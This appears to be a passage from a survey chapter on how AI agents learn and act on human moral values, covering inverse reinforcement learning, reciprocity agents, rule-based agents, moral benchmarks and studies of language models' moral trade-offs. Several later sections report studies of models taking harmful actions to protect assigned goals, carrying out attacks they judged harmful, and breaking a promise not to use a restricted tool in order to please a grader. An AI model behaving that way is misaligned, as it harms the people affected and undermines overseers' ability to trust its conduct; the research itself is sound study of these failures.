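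All these methods become less reliable if the system influences the person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose values respond to their neighbours, to changing social conditions and to a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. When social conditions change steadily, the user's values lag behind those that would suit the new conditions best. The paper's formula for a single user gives a lag of 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, 0.08 with the default level of influence, and 0.44 if the assistant also updates its average ten times more slowly.

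The simulation counts adapting to new conditions as good by definition, so it can't represent a change that people ought to resist. It also makes fast updating look safer than it is, because an assistant that updates quickly would learn from its user's careless answers too.

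## How can an agent act on values it has learned from people?

The models of the Moral Machine and the kidney study start from a description that lists who is in danger, two options and the outcome of each. A delivery robot that comes across a person in a river has no such description. It must first recognise, from the pixels and distances its sensors supply, that the shape in the water is a person who needs help. It doesn't know how long the person can stay afloat. It also makes a long series of choices, and a detour now may leave it too far away to help later.

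Engineers often treat such problems as *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected total, so its choices depend on its predictions as well as its values. Suppose a robot earns 10 for rescuing a drowning person and 1 for delivering a parcel. It can reach the person in three steps, or in five if it delivers the parcel first. If the person has a 10% chance of drowning at each step, going straight there is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3, and delivering first is worth 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 6.9. If the chance is 5%, the figures are 8.6 and 8.7, so the robot delivers the parcel first. Two robots with identical values can therefore act differently if they estimate the risk differently, and an onlooker who sees only the detour may conclude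 that one of them places less value on saving people.

### From behaviour to a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. The child who inferred her father's weights from two Saturdays was solving a one-step version. When behaviour consists of many steps, a common method goes as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward for each situation.
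2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most under these rewards.
3. Compare how often this behaviour leads to each situation with how often people ended up there.
4. Raise the rewards of situations that people reached more often, lower the others, and return to step 2.

If people put 16% of their onions on a shared counter, for example, and the program currently puts 5% there, it raises the reward for putting onions on the counter. It stops when the two percentages roughly match. The method takes a lot of computation because every round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

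Inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour rarely gives a single answer. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, including whatever the person did. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The person may also never have faced a choice that would distinguish two possible motives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons.

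Here are two invented reward functions for a cook:

| | Picking up an onion | Putting it in her own pot | Giving it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Function B | 3 | −2 | −2.7 |

If she has to put down every onion she picks up, each trip earns 1 or 0.3 under either function, so both functions predict the same behaviour. But B seems to describe someone who loves holding onions and hates giving them away. If an agent already holds an onion, has no pot, and may keep it, giving the onion away gains it 0.3 under A but loses it 2.7 under B, so an agent using B keeps the onion.

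*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, watching two agents with the same rewards can remove the ambiguity about what those rewards are, provided the agents differ in their surroundings or in how heavily they discount the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ambiguity is often harmless, because all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. This is much less reassuring when an agent uses the learned rewards outside the environment where it learned them.

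### Two groups and an onion

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to teach agents how generous two groups of people were in an online cooking game. The players were 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States. In each 60-second round, a player earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered. The player's onions were close to the stove, but a cook in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk further for theirs and kept asking for help. Players didn't know that this cook was a computer program. They could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, which left less time to earn points.

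In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants gave away 0.14. The difference is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Individuals varied much more than the groups did, and the standard deviation within each group (0.28 and 0.21) was larger than the group's average.

The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the white participants and 52% of the Latino ones. Men shared more than women, and the effect of gender was twice as large as the effect of group. The difference between the groups remained significant when the researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation. But they trained the agents on what participants did, without adjusting for gender, so part of what the agents learned as a cultural difference may be a difference between men and women.

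The training data were 2,958 trips from the first round, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. Only 476 ended at the shared counter. The reward function was a small neural network that converted 18 numbers into one reward. Fourteen described the agent's position and direction, and the other four indicated whether there were onions on the counter, in the agent's pot, in its hands and in the other cook's hands. The researchers trained one network on the Latino participants' trips and another on the white participants' trips. On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot were worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 to the agent that learned from Latino participants and 0.08 to the one that learned from white participants.

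The first weight is more than three times the second, although Latino participants gave away only 1.7 times as many onions per soup. Weights need not be proportional to behaviour, so these two weights shouldn't be read as measurements of how much each group cares.

The researchers tested both networks on six new kitchen layouts without further training, and in every layout the one trained on Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing relative to cooking. They then tried a different problem, in which an agent with an income and unpredictable expenses could, at each of 100 steps, keep its money or donate 1 unit to a poorer agent. They translated the weights by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent with the higher weight on sharing donated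 more often. Both agents tended to donate when they were well off and the other agent had run out of money.

An agent that runs out of money for one step loses 2 units of reward, because it misses the 1 for having money and receives the penalty. Keeping the other agent solvent for a step earns it 0.27 with the higher weight or 0.08 with the lower. By a rough calculation, a donation that is sure to keep the other agent solvent raises the donor's expected reward if it increases the donor's own risk of running out by less than 13.5 percentage points with the higher weight, or 4 with the lower. The agent with the higher weight could hardly have donated less than the one with the lower weight, so the test mainly shows that the translation worked.

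The more important test would be whether Latino people donate more than white people in this second game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this test and mention one reason the prediction might fail. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when researchers described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

The study is a proof of concept showing that an agent can pick up a difference in average behaviour between two groups and keep it when the task changes. It can't show that the difference comes from culture, or that the method would work for honesty or loyalty, because it covered only two groups from one country and one kind of generous act. It's also unclear whether the agents learned something lasting. By the third round the groups no longer differed significantly, and participants whom the program had helped in the second round gave away more onions than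 before. The weights may partly reflect what people expected from a stranger in the first minute of a game. Participants also received a fixed payment whatever their score, so they lost only points by giving.

### An agent that gives to its own kind

An agent that gives everyone's utility the same weight is easy to exploit. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built an agent with recursive utility, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which weights each partner's utility by how strongly it believes that the partner shares its utility function.

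In the simplest version, the agent starts with a 50% belief that a new partner, Alice, is like itself, a 25% belief that she is selfish and values only her own payoff, and a 25% belief that she is altruistic and values everyone's payoff equally. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the agent gives when its belief that Alice is like itself is above one third. The table shows what the agent concludes from one move by Alice if players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time (an invented rate).

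| What happens | Like itself | Selfish | Altruistic | The agent's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps | 9% | 86% | 5% | Keep |
| The agent keeps by mistake, then Alice keeps | 66% | 33% | 2% | Give |
| The agent keeps by mistake, then Alice gives | 9% | 5% | 86% | Keep |

In the second row, the agent forgives Alice for answering a refusal with a refusal. More troublingly, in the third row the agent stops giving to Alice after she returns good for ill, because she is an altruist and not a fellow reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this agent a "parochial cooperator". It values people who share its conditional attitude, a narrower group than the people who would be kind to it.

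The Bayesian Reciprocator competed in simulated populations where players copy strategies that earn more. In one set of tests, a program generated a new game for every interaction, varying the options, costs and benefits. Against selfish and altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, it remained the most common as long as players made mistakes less than 30% of the time. It also succeeded when players met only once, provided enough others were watching.

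Simpler strategies can't play games that keep changing, so the researchers compared them with the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each does better in any single round by refusing. *Tit-for-tat* copies the partner's last move, so one accidental refusal can set off a long exchange of retaliation. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a move that went well and changes one that didn't. The other strategies included one that always forgives and one that extorts. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. The simpler cooperative strategies collapsed once the error rate passed 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator survived at two to three times that rate.

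These results are good evidence for inferring motives instead of reacting to the last move. But in every contest, the agent's list of possible types included all the rivals it would meet, and the agent knew what every option was worth to everyone. It would have neither advantage with human partners, and no people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how it would treat them.

### Learning reasons from corrections

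The agents described so far weigh one payoff against another. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that instead follows rules of the form "if there is a person in the water, rescue them". It starts with no moral rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, which corrects its actions and gives the reasons. The judge was a program in the experiments, but it could be a person or a committee.

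The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Someone may be standing on the bridge, and someone else may fall into the river. If the agent keeps delivering while a person is drowning, the judge names the duty it neglected (to rescue) and the reason for that duty (a person is in the water), and the agent adds this as a rule. When a rule sets a goal, such as rescuing someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes control. Rules can also set limits, such as not pushing people off the bridge, and the agent is then blocked from actions that would break them.

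Sometimes the only quick way to the drowning person is through the person on the bridge, so no action satisfies both rules. If the agent hasn't ranked the rules, it picks one at random to follow. If the judge disagrees, the agent permanently ranks the rule it neglected above the one it followed. The judge in these experiments always put rescue first.

In 1,000 test runs, the trained agent completed every delivery and rescued someone in all 631 runs where a person was in the water. It faced the conflict 44 times and pushed the person off the bridge each time. Dargasz compared it with an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. That agent also completed every delivery, rescued someone in all 874 runs where a rescue was needed, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in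 time.

Dargasz regards the weighted agent's success as overfitting, meaning that it learned the details of one simulation too well. It had learned how long people stay afloat and where they fall in, and it went to that spot in advance. The criticism is fair, but the rule-following agent had a similar problem. When the danger spot moved, it rescued people in only 99 of 396 runs, because its rescue network kept heading for the old place. The weighted agent did so in 61 of 791. The rule-following agent was easier to repair because it separates *what to do* from *how to do it*. It needed only a new rescue network, while the weighted agent needed new weights and complete retraining.

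The rules also ignore probability. In another test, every run began with the conflict, a collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person off the bridge, and the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. The agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed someone in 456. When the chance of dying at each step was 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450. It still rushed across the bridge every time, because its reasons did not include the drowning person's chance of survival.

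Dargasz accepts this limitation but also sees an advantage in it, because an agent that weighs expected outcomes may suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with no moral importance. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because such an agent switches at the point where it values the two options equally, so by its own weights it loses almost nothing by choosing either. The greater danger is that its designers have set that point wrongly without noticing, and a written priority is much easier for people to find and dispute.

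In the same conflict, an agent trained by inverse reinforcement learning would trade one person's safety against the other's at whatever rate its demonstrators seemed to use. If none of them had faced such a conflict, their behaviour might fit many rates. The Bayesian Reciprocator would use each person's reputation to estimate the probability that the person is like itself, and weight their welfare by that probability. Suppose the person on the bridge would lose 10 by falling in and the drowning person would gain 10 by being rescued. If the agent is 66% sure that the drowning person is like itself and 9% sure about the person on the bridge, pushing is worth 6.6 − 0.9 = 5.7. If the two people changed places, pushing would be worth −5.7. Its utility function includes no penalty for the act of pushing someone.

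### Ranked norms over many steps

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can respect a whole ranking of norms. The benchmark has 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem. A robot earns reward for reaching a goal while trolleys approach people, animals and other robots. It can pull levers or push bystanders, but it has to get to them in time. The designers supply the norms, so the benchmark tests only whether an agent can act on values that somebody has already specified.

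Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each norm above it has a weight of

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / 0.01

With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. This ensures that even a one-point improvement (0.01) on the higher norm outweighs everything below it. In one world, the robot can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three die, or push one person to their death to save the five. These are the resulting scores under two rankings:

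| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, two additional deaths lower the score by only 0.002. In one of the benchmark's rankings, which has six norms, the top norm has about 21 billion times the weight of the bottom one. A high score is therefore informative about compliance with the top norm but tells us almost nothing about compliance with the rest.

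Rosen and colleagues trained agents with several standard methods. The ranking in the first two columns puts minimising human deaths first, and the one in the last column puts avoiding personal harm to humans first.

| How the agent chooses or learns | Standard lever problem | Complex lever problem | Push, pull or sacrifice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus a moral cost | 0.935 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
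| Task reward with a limit on moral cost, method 1 | 0.890 | 0.470 | 0.849 |
| Task reward with a limit on moral cost, method 2 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| Task reward only | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.192 |
| Random moves | 0.297 | 0.051 | 0.955 |

In all three problems, an agent trained only on its task did worse than one that moved at random. Subtracting a moral cost from the reward worked best, but even this method had trouble with the complex problem. The two methods that limit the cost have the same aim but very different results, so writing down the right norms is clearly not enough. Rosen and colleagues highlight the contrast between 0.996 and 0.192 in the last column, but random moves score 0.955 there. The top norm requires only that the robot not push anyone, and a robot moving at random probably seldom does.

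The moral cost counts only the first time the agent breaks a given norm in each run, which is a problem when the agent makes several choices in sequence. After one push, the norm "do not push" gives it no reason to avoid a second, although a separate norm may still count the additional victim. People, by contrast, tend to judge a repeat offence more harshly. Strict rankings also can't represent two duties of equal force, a limitation that Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

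### What people supply, and what happens when the situation is new

Inverse reinforcement learning requires people only to behave as they normally do, but it needs many examples of their behaviour. The onion agents used almost 3,000 trips to learn about one choice between two options. They can also respond only to the features their designers chose. If the other cook were allergic to onions, the agents would keep handing them over, because their reward depends on whether the other cook has an onion, not on whether the onion benefits the cook.

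The Bayesian Reciprocator can learn from a handful of actions if someone has first listed the types of people it may meet. It has to fit anyone else into the nearest type. A woman who keeps her money because her rent is due looks selfish to an agent that doesn't know about the rent. The agent also assumes that everyone saw the same events. In tests where players met only once, selfish players took over when 7.5% of observations were wrong, and gossip could easily be wrong more often than that.

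A judge's correction is far more efficient, since one sentence can add a rule that applies to every later case with the same facts. But the judge must be present, know the reason and have the authority to decide. A ranking of norms requires even more, because people must settle every priority before the agent starts. An agent with rules or ranked norms will ignore any consideration nobody thought to include, even one that would be obvious to a passer-by.

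None of these experiments required an agent to recognise the morally relevant facts for itself. The games supplied the payoffs and the positions of the onions, and the bridge simulation told the rule-following agent that a person was in the water. If that agent had to rely on a camera, it might mistake a swimmer for someone drowning, or a drowning person for driftwood, and then apply a good rule to the wrong facts.

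Corrections also come only after the agent has acted. In a simulation, the agent can let someone drown, receive the judge's correction and start again. In the real world, somebody would have to give it an initial set of rules before using it, as Dargasz suggests, and those rules would have to cover emergencies where letting it learn from a mistake would be unacceptable.

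## What changes when the agent is a language model?

Unlike the rule-following agent on the bridge, a language model can often work out from an ordinary description who is in danger, and its training enables it to give moral judgments on almost any subject. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including novels, sermons, court rulings and everyday arguments. They then score its answers, using human raters, other models or automatic checks, and train it to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

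Neither stage produces an explicit weight for kin or for strangers. Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow, but these are written in words and rarely specify how much each principle counts against the others. The trade-offs depend on billions of parameters that nobody can read like a table of weights. So researchers estimate a model's moral weights the way they estimate a person's, from its choices. In some ways this is easier than with people. Kim and colleagues had 13 answers from each visitor to the Moral Machine, whereas a researcher can give one language model thousands of dilemmas, each in a new conversation. With many models, the researcher can also read the probability of each answer directly.

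### Text or feedback?

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked how one set of weights changes during training. They borrowed a model of politeness from psychology. Somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. Each possible reply has a utility, which feeds into a softmax choice rule:

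U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

The last term measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. People trying to be both honest and kind often say something like "not amazing".

The researchers fitted these weights to language models' multiple-choice replies at regular points in the feedback stage. They tested every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback, even though one set of feedback emphasised truthfulness and the other avoiding harm.

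The experiment doesn't show whether values come mostly from text or from feedback, because the starting models had already been through their makers' own feedback training. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters. A safer reading is that late feedback adjusts existing weights and may not move them far.

### Trolleys in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the Moral Machine's dilemmas into short texts, machine-translated them, and gave 19 models 460 dilemmas in each of 107 languages. They summarised each model's choices with six numbers, such as how often it spared humans over pets or the young over the old. They then measured the Euclidean distance between these numbers and the same six for people, which can range from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had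 a distance below 0.6, and GPT-4o Mini had the largest.

The distance is easy to misread. Suppose 75% of people choose the first option on all six themes. A model that always sides with the majority scores √(6 × 0.25²) = 0.61. A model that chooses each option half the time also scores 0.61, although it has no preferences. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's poor score mainly to all-or-nothing answers like the first model's. A person who always saved the human over the dog would also look misaligned by this measure, because it compares an individual's choices with the proportions in a whole population.

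The results also varied with the language of the question. The best-matching model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models did no worse in languages with few speakers. All 19 models are now old, and the test may be hard to repeat on newer ones, because the later models in the study refused to choose much more often than the earlier ones. The researchers reduced refusals by starting the answer for the model and leaving it to complete the sentence with one of the two groups.

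### What written principles leave open

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between values well beyond road accidents. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user who is presenting to the board in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

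Twelve models from four developers answered more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, a Claude model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every answer on it. The models' answers differed substantially on over 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI tended to prioritise efficiency.

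Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and shared one published specification. A panel of three grading models found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the requests where these models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In some of these requests, two of the specification's principles conflicted, so any answer would break one. The graders agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted a principle differently.

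The same list of principles can be weighted in quite different ways, and training determines the weighting in ways the developer may not have chosen. The evidence that the models disagree is stronger than the evidence for each developer's profile, which depends partly on how a Claude model classifies qualities such as emotional depth. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The same facts in different words

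A weighted sum over outcomes should give the same answer whenever the outcomes are the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on 22 models with 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family.

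Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stating the benefit explicitly had the largest effect on average, although the benefit was already implied. Models that were initially strict shifted by similar amounts to lenient ones.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was different. Adding family to a dilemma shifted people's answers by 12 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and the explicit benefit by 8. Models that agreed with people about the basic dilemmas did not reliably respond to the same details, though the comparison is rough because it covers only 20 dilemmas.

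The family version also makes it unclear what these weights measure. In the 2017 theory, a person who breaks a rule for her family reveals her kin weight. A language model has no family, so when a prompt says the hostages are its relatives, its answer presumably draws on what it has learned about how people with relatives choose, or ought to choose. The fitted weight may therefore describe the role in the prompt rather than the model, and a different role could produce a different weight.

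Weighted sums still describe some of these choices fairly well. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in which a model could protect its goal only by doing the harm. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. Then they predicted its choices in the conflicts:

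tendency to do harm = constant + b × importance − c × severity

The short formula combining importance and severity explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. Giving each goal and harm its own effect, and still adding the effects together, raised the figure to 81%. Most of what the short formula missed was therefore specific to individual goals and harms and had little to do with how they combined. The study tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is no longer a recent model.

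### From a stated choice to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager also checked whether the model did what it had chosen. After it picked an option, they asked it to act by calling one of two software tools. They sometimes inserted the answer themselves so they could also test choices the model rarely makes. The model called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after a harmful answer and 3% of the time after a refusal.

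That looks like excellent agreement between word and deed, but the action came directly after the choice, in the same conversation. The results changed a great deal when the researchers embedded 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces and varied how the model had to respond:

| How the model meets the conflict | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describes its next step in a sentence | 47.8% |
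| Issues its next step as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Works in a mailbox, with the harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
| Works in a mailbox and has to infer the option | 25.4% |
| Works in a mailbox and has to find the facts as well | 2.8% |

No single weight on harm fits every row. Because 84% of the runs in the last row ended without the model either doing the harm or refusing to, a tester who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the model has a high regard for avoiding harm. A tester who saw only the first row would underestimate how often the model does harm once it can issue a command.

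A judgment the model gives in a separate conversation constrains its behavior even less. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a model that often judged an attack harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried out such attacks when given the task.

Another way to test a model's utility function is to offer the model something it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as a policy being adopted or a number of lives being saved in one country or another. They then estimated the models' utilities with an approach from *Utility Engineering* (2025). The procedure described there chooses pairs as it goes, concentrating on those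 that have close estimated utilities and have rarely been compared. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were very coherent.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know what the prompt had promised compared pairs of pieces:

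| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Strong plea for effort, against none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse, but they didn't write better to bring about outcomes they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation in other settings. This is convincing for the quality of writing, but the rankings might still affect what a model does when its task is to decide who receives something. A conscientious doctor works equally hard for patients she likes and patients she doesn't, yet her preferences would show in whom she invites to dinner. The sponsor was also imaginary, which might explain why the rankings had no effect,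 although the harmful causes were just as imaginary and did change the writing.

### Do such agents learn from one another?

In the 2017 theory, values spread because people watch one another and adjust. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) looks for the simplest form of adjustment, between two agents who share a decision. Each player chooses one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carry a higher risk of predator attack. The pair ends up halfway between the two choices and splits the gains and losses equally. The study compares 764 people with 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents whose prompts described them as cautious, neutral or bold.

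They fitted a social weight, w, to each player:

value of a place = w × closeness to the partner's expected choice + (1 − w) × own rating

Closeness is 1 at the partner's expected choice and falls off quickly with distance. Suppose a player rates place 7 at 1 and place 4 at 0.6, and expects the partner to choose 4. With the average human weight on closeness of 0.34, place 4 is worth 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.74 and place 7 about 0.66, so the player favours place 4. With the agents' average weight of 0.21, place 4 is worth 0.68 and place 7 about 0.79, so the player favours place 7.

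The fitted weight was zero or negative for 42% of the agents, meaning they ignored their partners or moved away from them. On average, cautious and bold agents still drifted towards each other, as people do. But people closed roughly 37% of the gap from one round to the next and also responded to their partner's latest move, whereas agents closed about 8% and showed no detectable response to that move.

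This w differs from the α of the 2017 theory. Both players receive the same payoff, so w can only measure deference to the partner's taste for risk, not concern for the partner's welfare. The prompts may also have lowered w, because an agent told to be bold follows that instruction by staying bold. Okada and colleagues tested only one model and did not pair agents with people.

Sixty rounds with a single partner may be too few for anything like socialisation. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post, offers a much larger test. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether its agents' posts moved towards what earned approval. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the 30% with the best scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30% with the worst, and converted all the posts into lists of numbers that place similar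 texts close together. Then they looked at the agent's next ten posts:

progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

If the next ten posts are 0.03 further from the unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08. Some movement will happen by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores among the posts. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical, and both centred on zero. Commenting on another agent's post had no visible effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no more similar to that post than its previous 20.

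Unlike the Twitter users whom Brady and colleagues studied, these agents didn't respond to approval, so in the terms of the 2017 theory they showed no sign of external alignment. This may be because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can learn from its readers only through what its memory records. If the memory leaves out the scores, the agent can't learn from them. The measure also captures topic and wording, so researchers might not notice if an agent became kinder while writing about the same things.

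The mix of values in a population of agents can change without any learning. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated bands of hunter-gatherers in which prompts told each agent to care about itself, its kin, those who reciprocate, or everyone. Children inherited their parents' values exactly. Over 20 runs, the agents who cared about everyone or about reciprocators had the most stable survival, and the selfish ones did badly. The survivors' values came to dominate because other agents died out, without any agent adopting another's values.

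### Holding a value or pleasing the grader

Allen had come to like short sentences, but while his mentor was still reading his work, nobody could have distinguished him from a student who only wanted praise. Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because training rewards whatever outputs the scoring process, or *grader*, rates highly. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that only pursues high scores will give the same answers.

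To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A capable model that is told the grader's preferences in the prompt may recognise a test and give the answer the testers seem to want, so they instead trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

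In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the copies broke the promise. The researchers used two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training:

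| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that simply valued keeping promises would behave the same way in both columns. One that deferred to the company's leadership would have a negative gap, because the leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late version did what the grader rewarded in both cases. If testers had seen only the 9% figure, they would have thought the late version was the more honest of the two.

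The method passed some checks. When the researchers trained models to please users, the grader or the leadership, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please on short programming tasks. On a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tests, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, the o3 result comes from unreleased versions of an older model, and on neutral questions of programming style, the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The evidence for newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

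A model's ability to recognise tests affects every estimate of its moral weights. If a model recognises a trolley problem as a test, its answer may reflect what it predicts the testers will reward, and more trolley problems would only measure that prediction more precisely. The two reward functions for the cook raised the same difficulty. Researchers need cases in which acting on the value and seeking approval lead to different choices, and the model must treat those cases as real for its answers to be informative.

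### When people learn from the models

People also adopt some of the advice they get from language models, then write text that developers use to train the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches people's existing values and beliefs and reduces their variety. The paper supports this with simulations and with records of how people used GPT models. In those records, diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the timing alone is weak evidence that anyone's values narrowed.

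In a simple hypothetical version of this loop, a model gives everyone the average view of its training text, and each generation of the model moves its users 20% of the way towards that average. The average stays the same, but the spread of opinion shrinks by 20% with each generation, to about a tenth of its original size after ten. If the average view is mistaken, the people who might have corrected it now mostly hold views close to it.

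A model that seeks its users' approval would tend to give each user's own view back to them instead of the average view. Opinions would stay as varied as before, but fewer people would have a reason to revise theirs. For example, someone who gives strangers a weight of 0.05 would keep hearing that 0.05 is about right.

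## Whose values should the agent act on?

A car that has to either swerve or stay can't act on the values of everyone on the road if they disagree, whereas a chatbot can give each user a different answer. Kim and colleagues estimate separate weights for each respondent but don't say how to combine them. Their model also estimates a group norm, but only to improve its estimates for individuals. Using that norm as the car's weights would be a further decision, and for this step Kim and colleagues point to a system based on voting.

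### One average voter

Noothigattu and colleagues describe that system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The data are 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. A program fits a set of weights to each visitor's answers, without using anyone else's.
3. The program averages the weights, counting every visitor equally.
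4. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The averaging happens in advance because a car in an emergency has only a split second to respond. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what to do.

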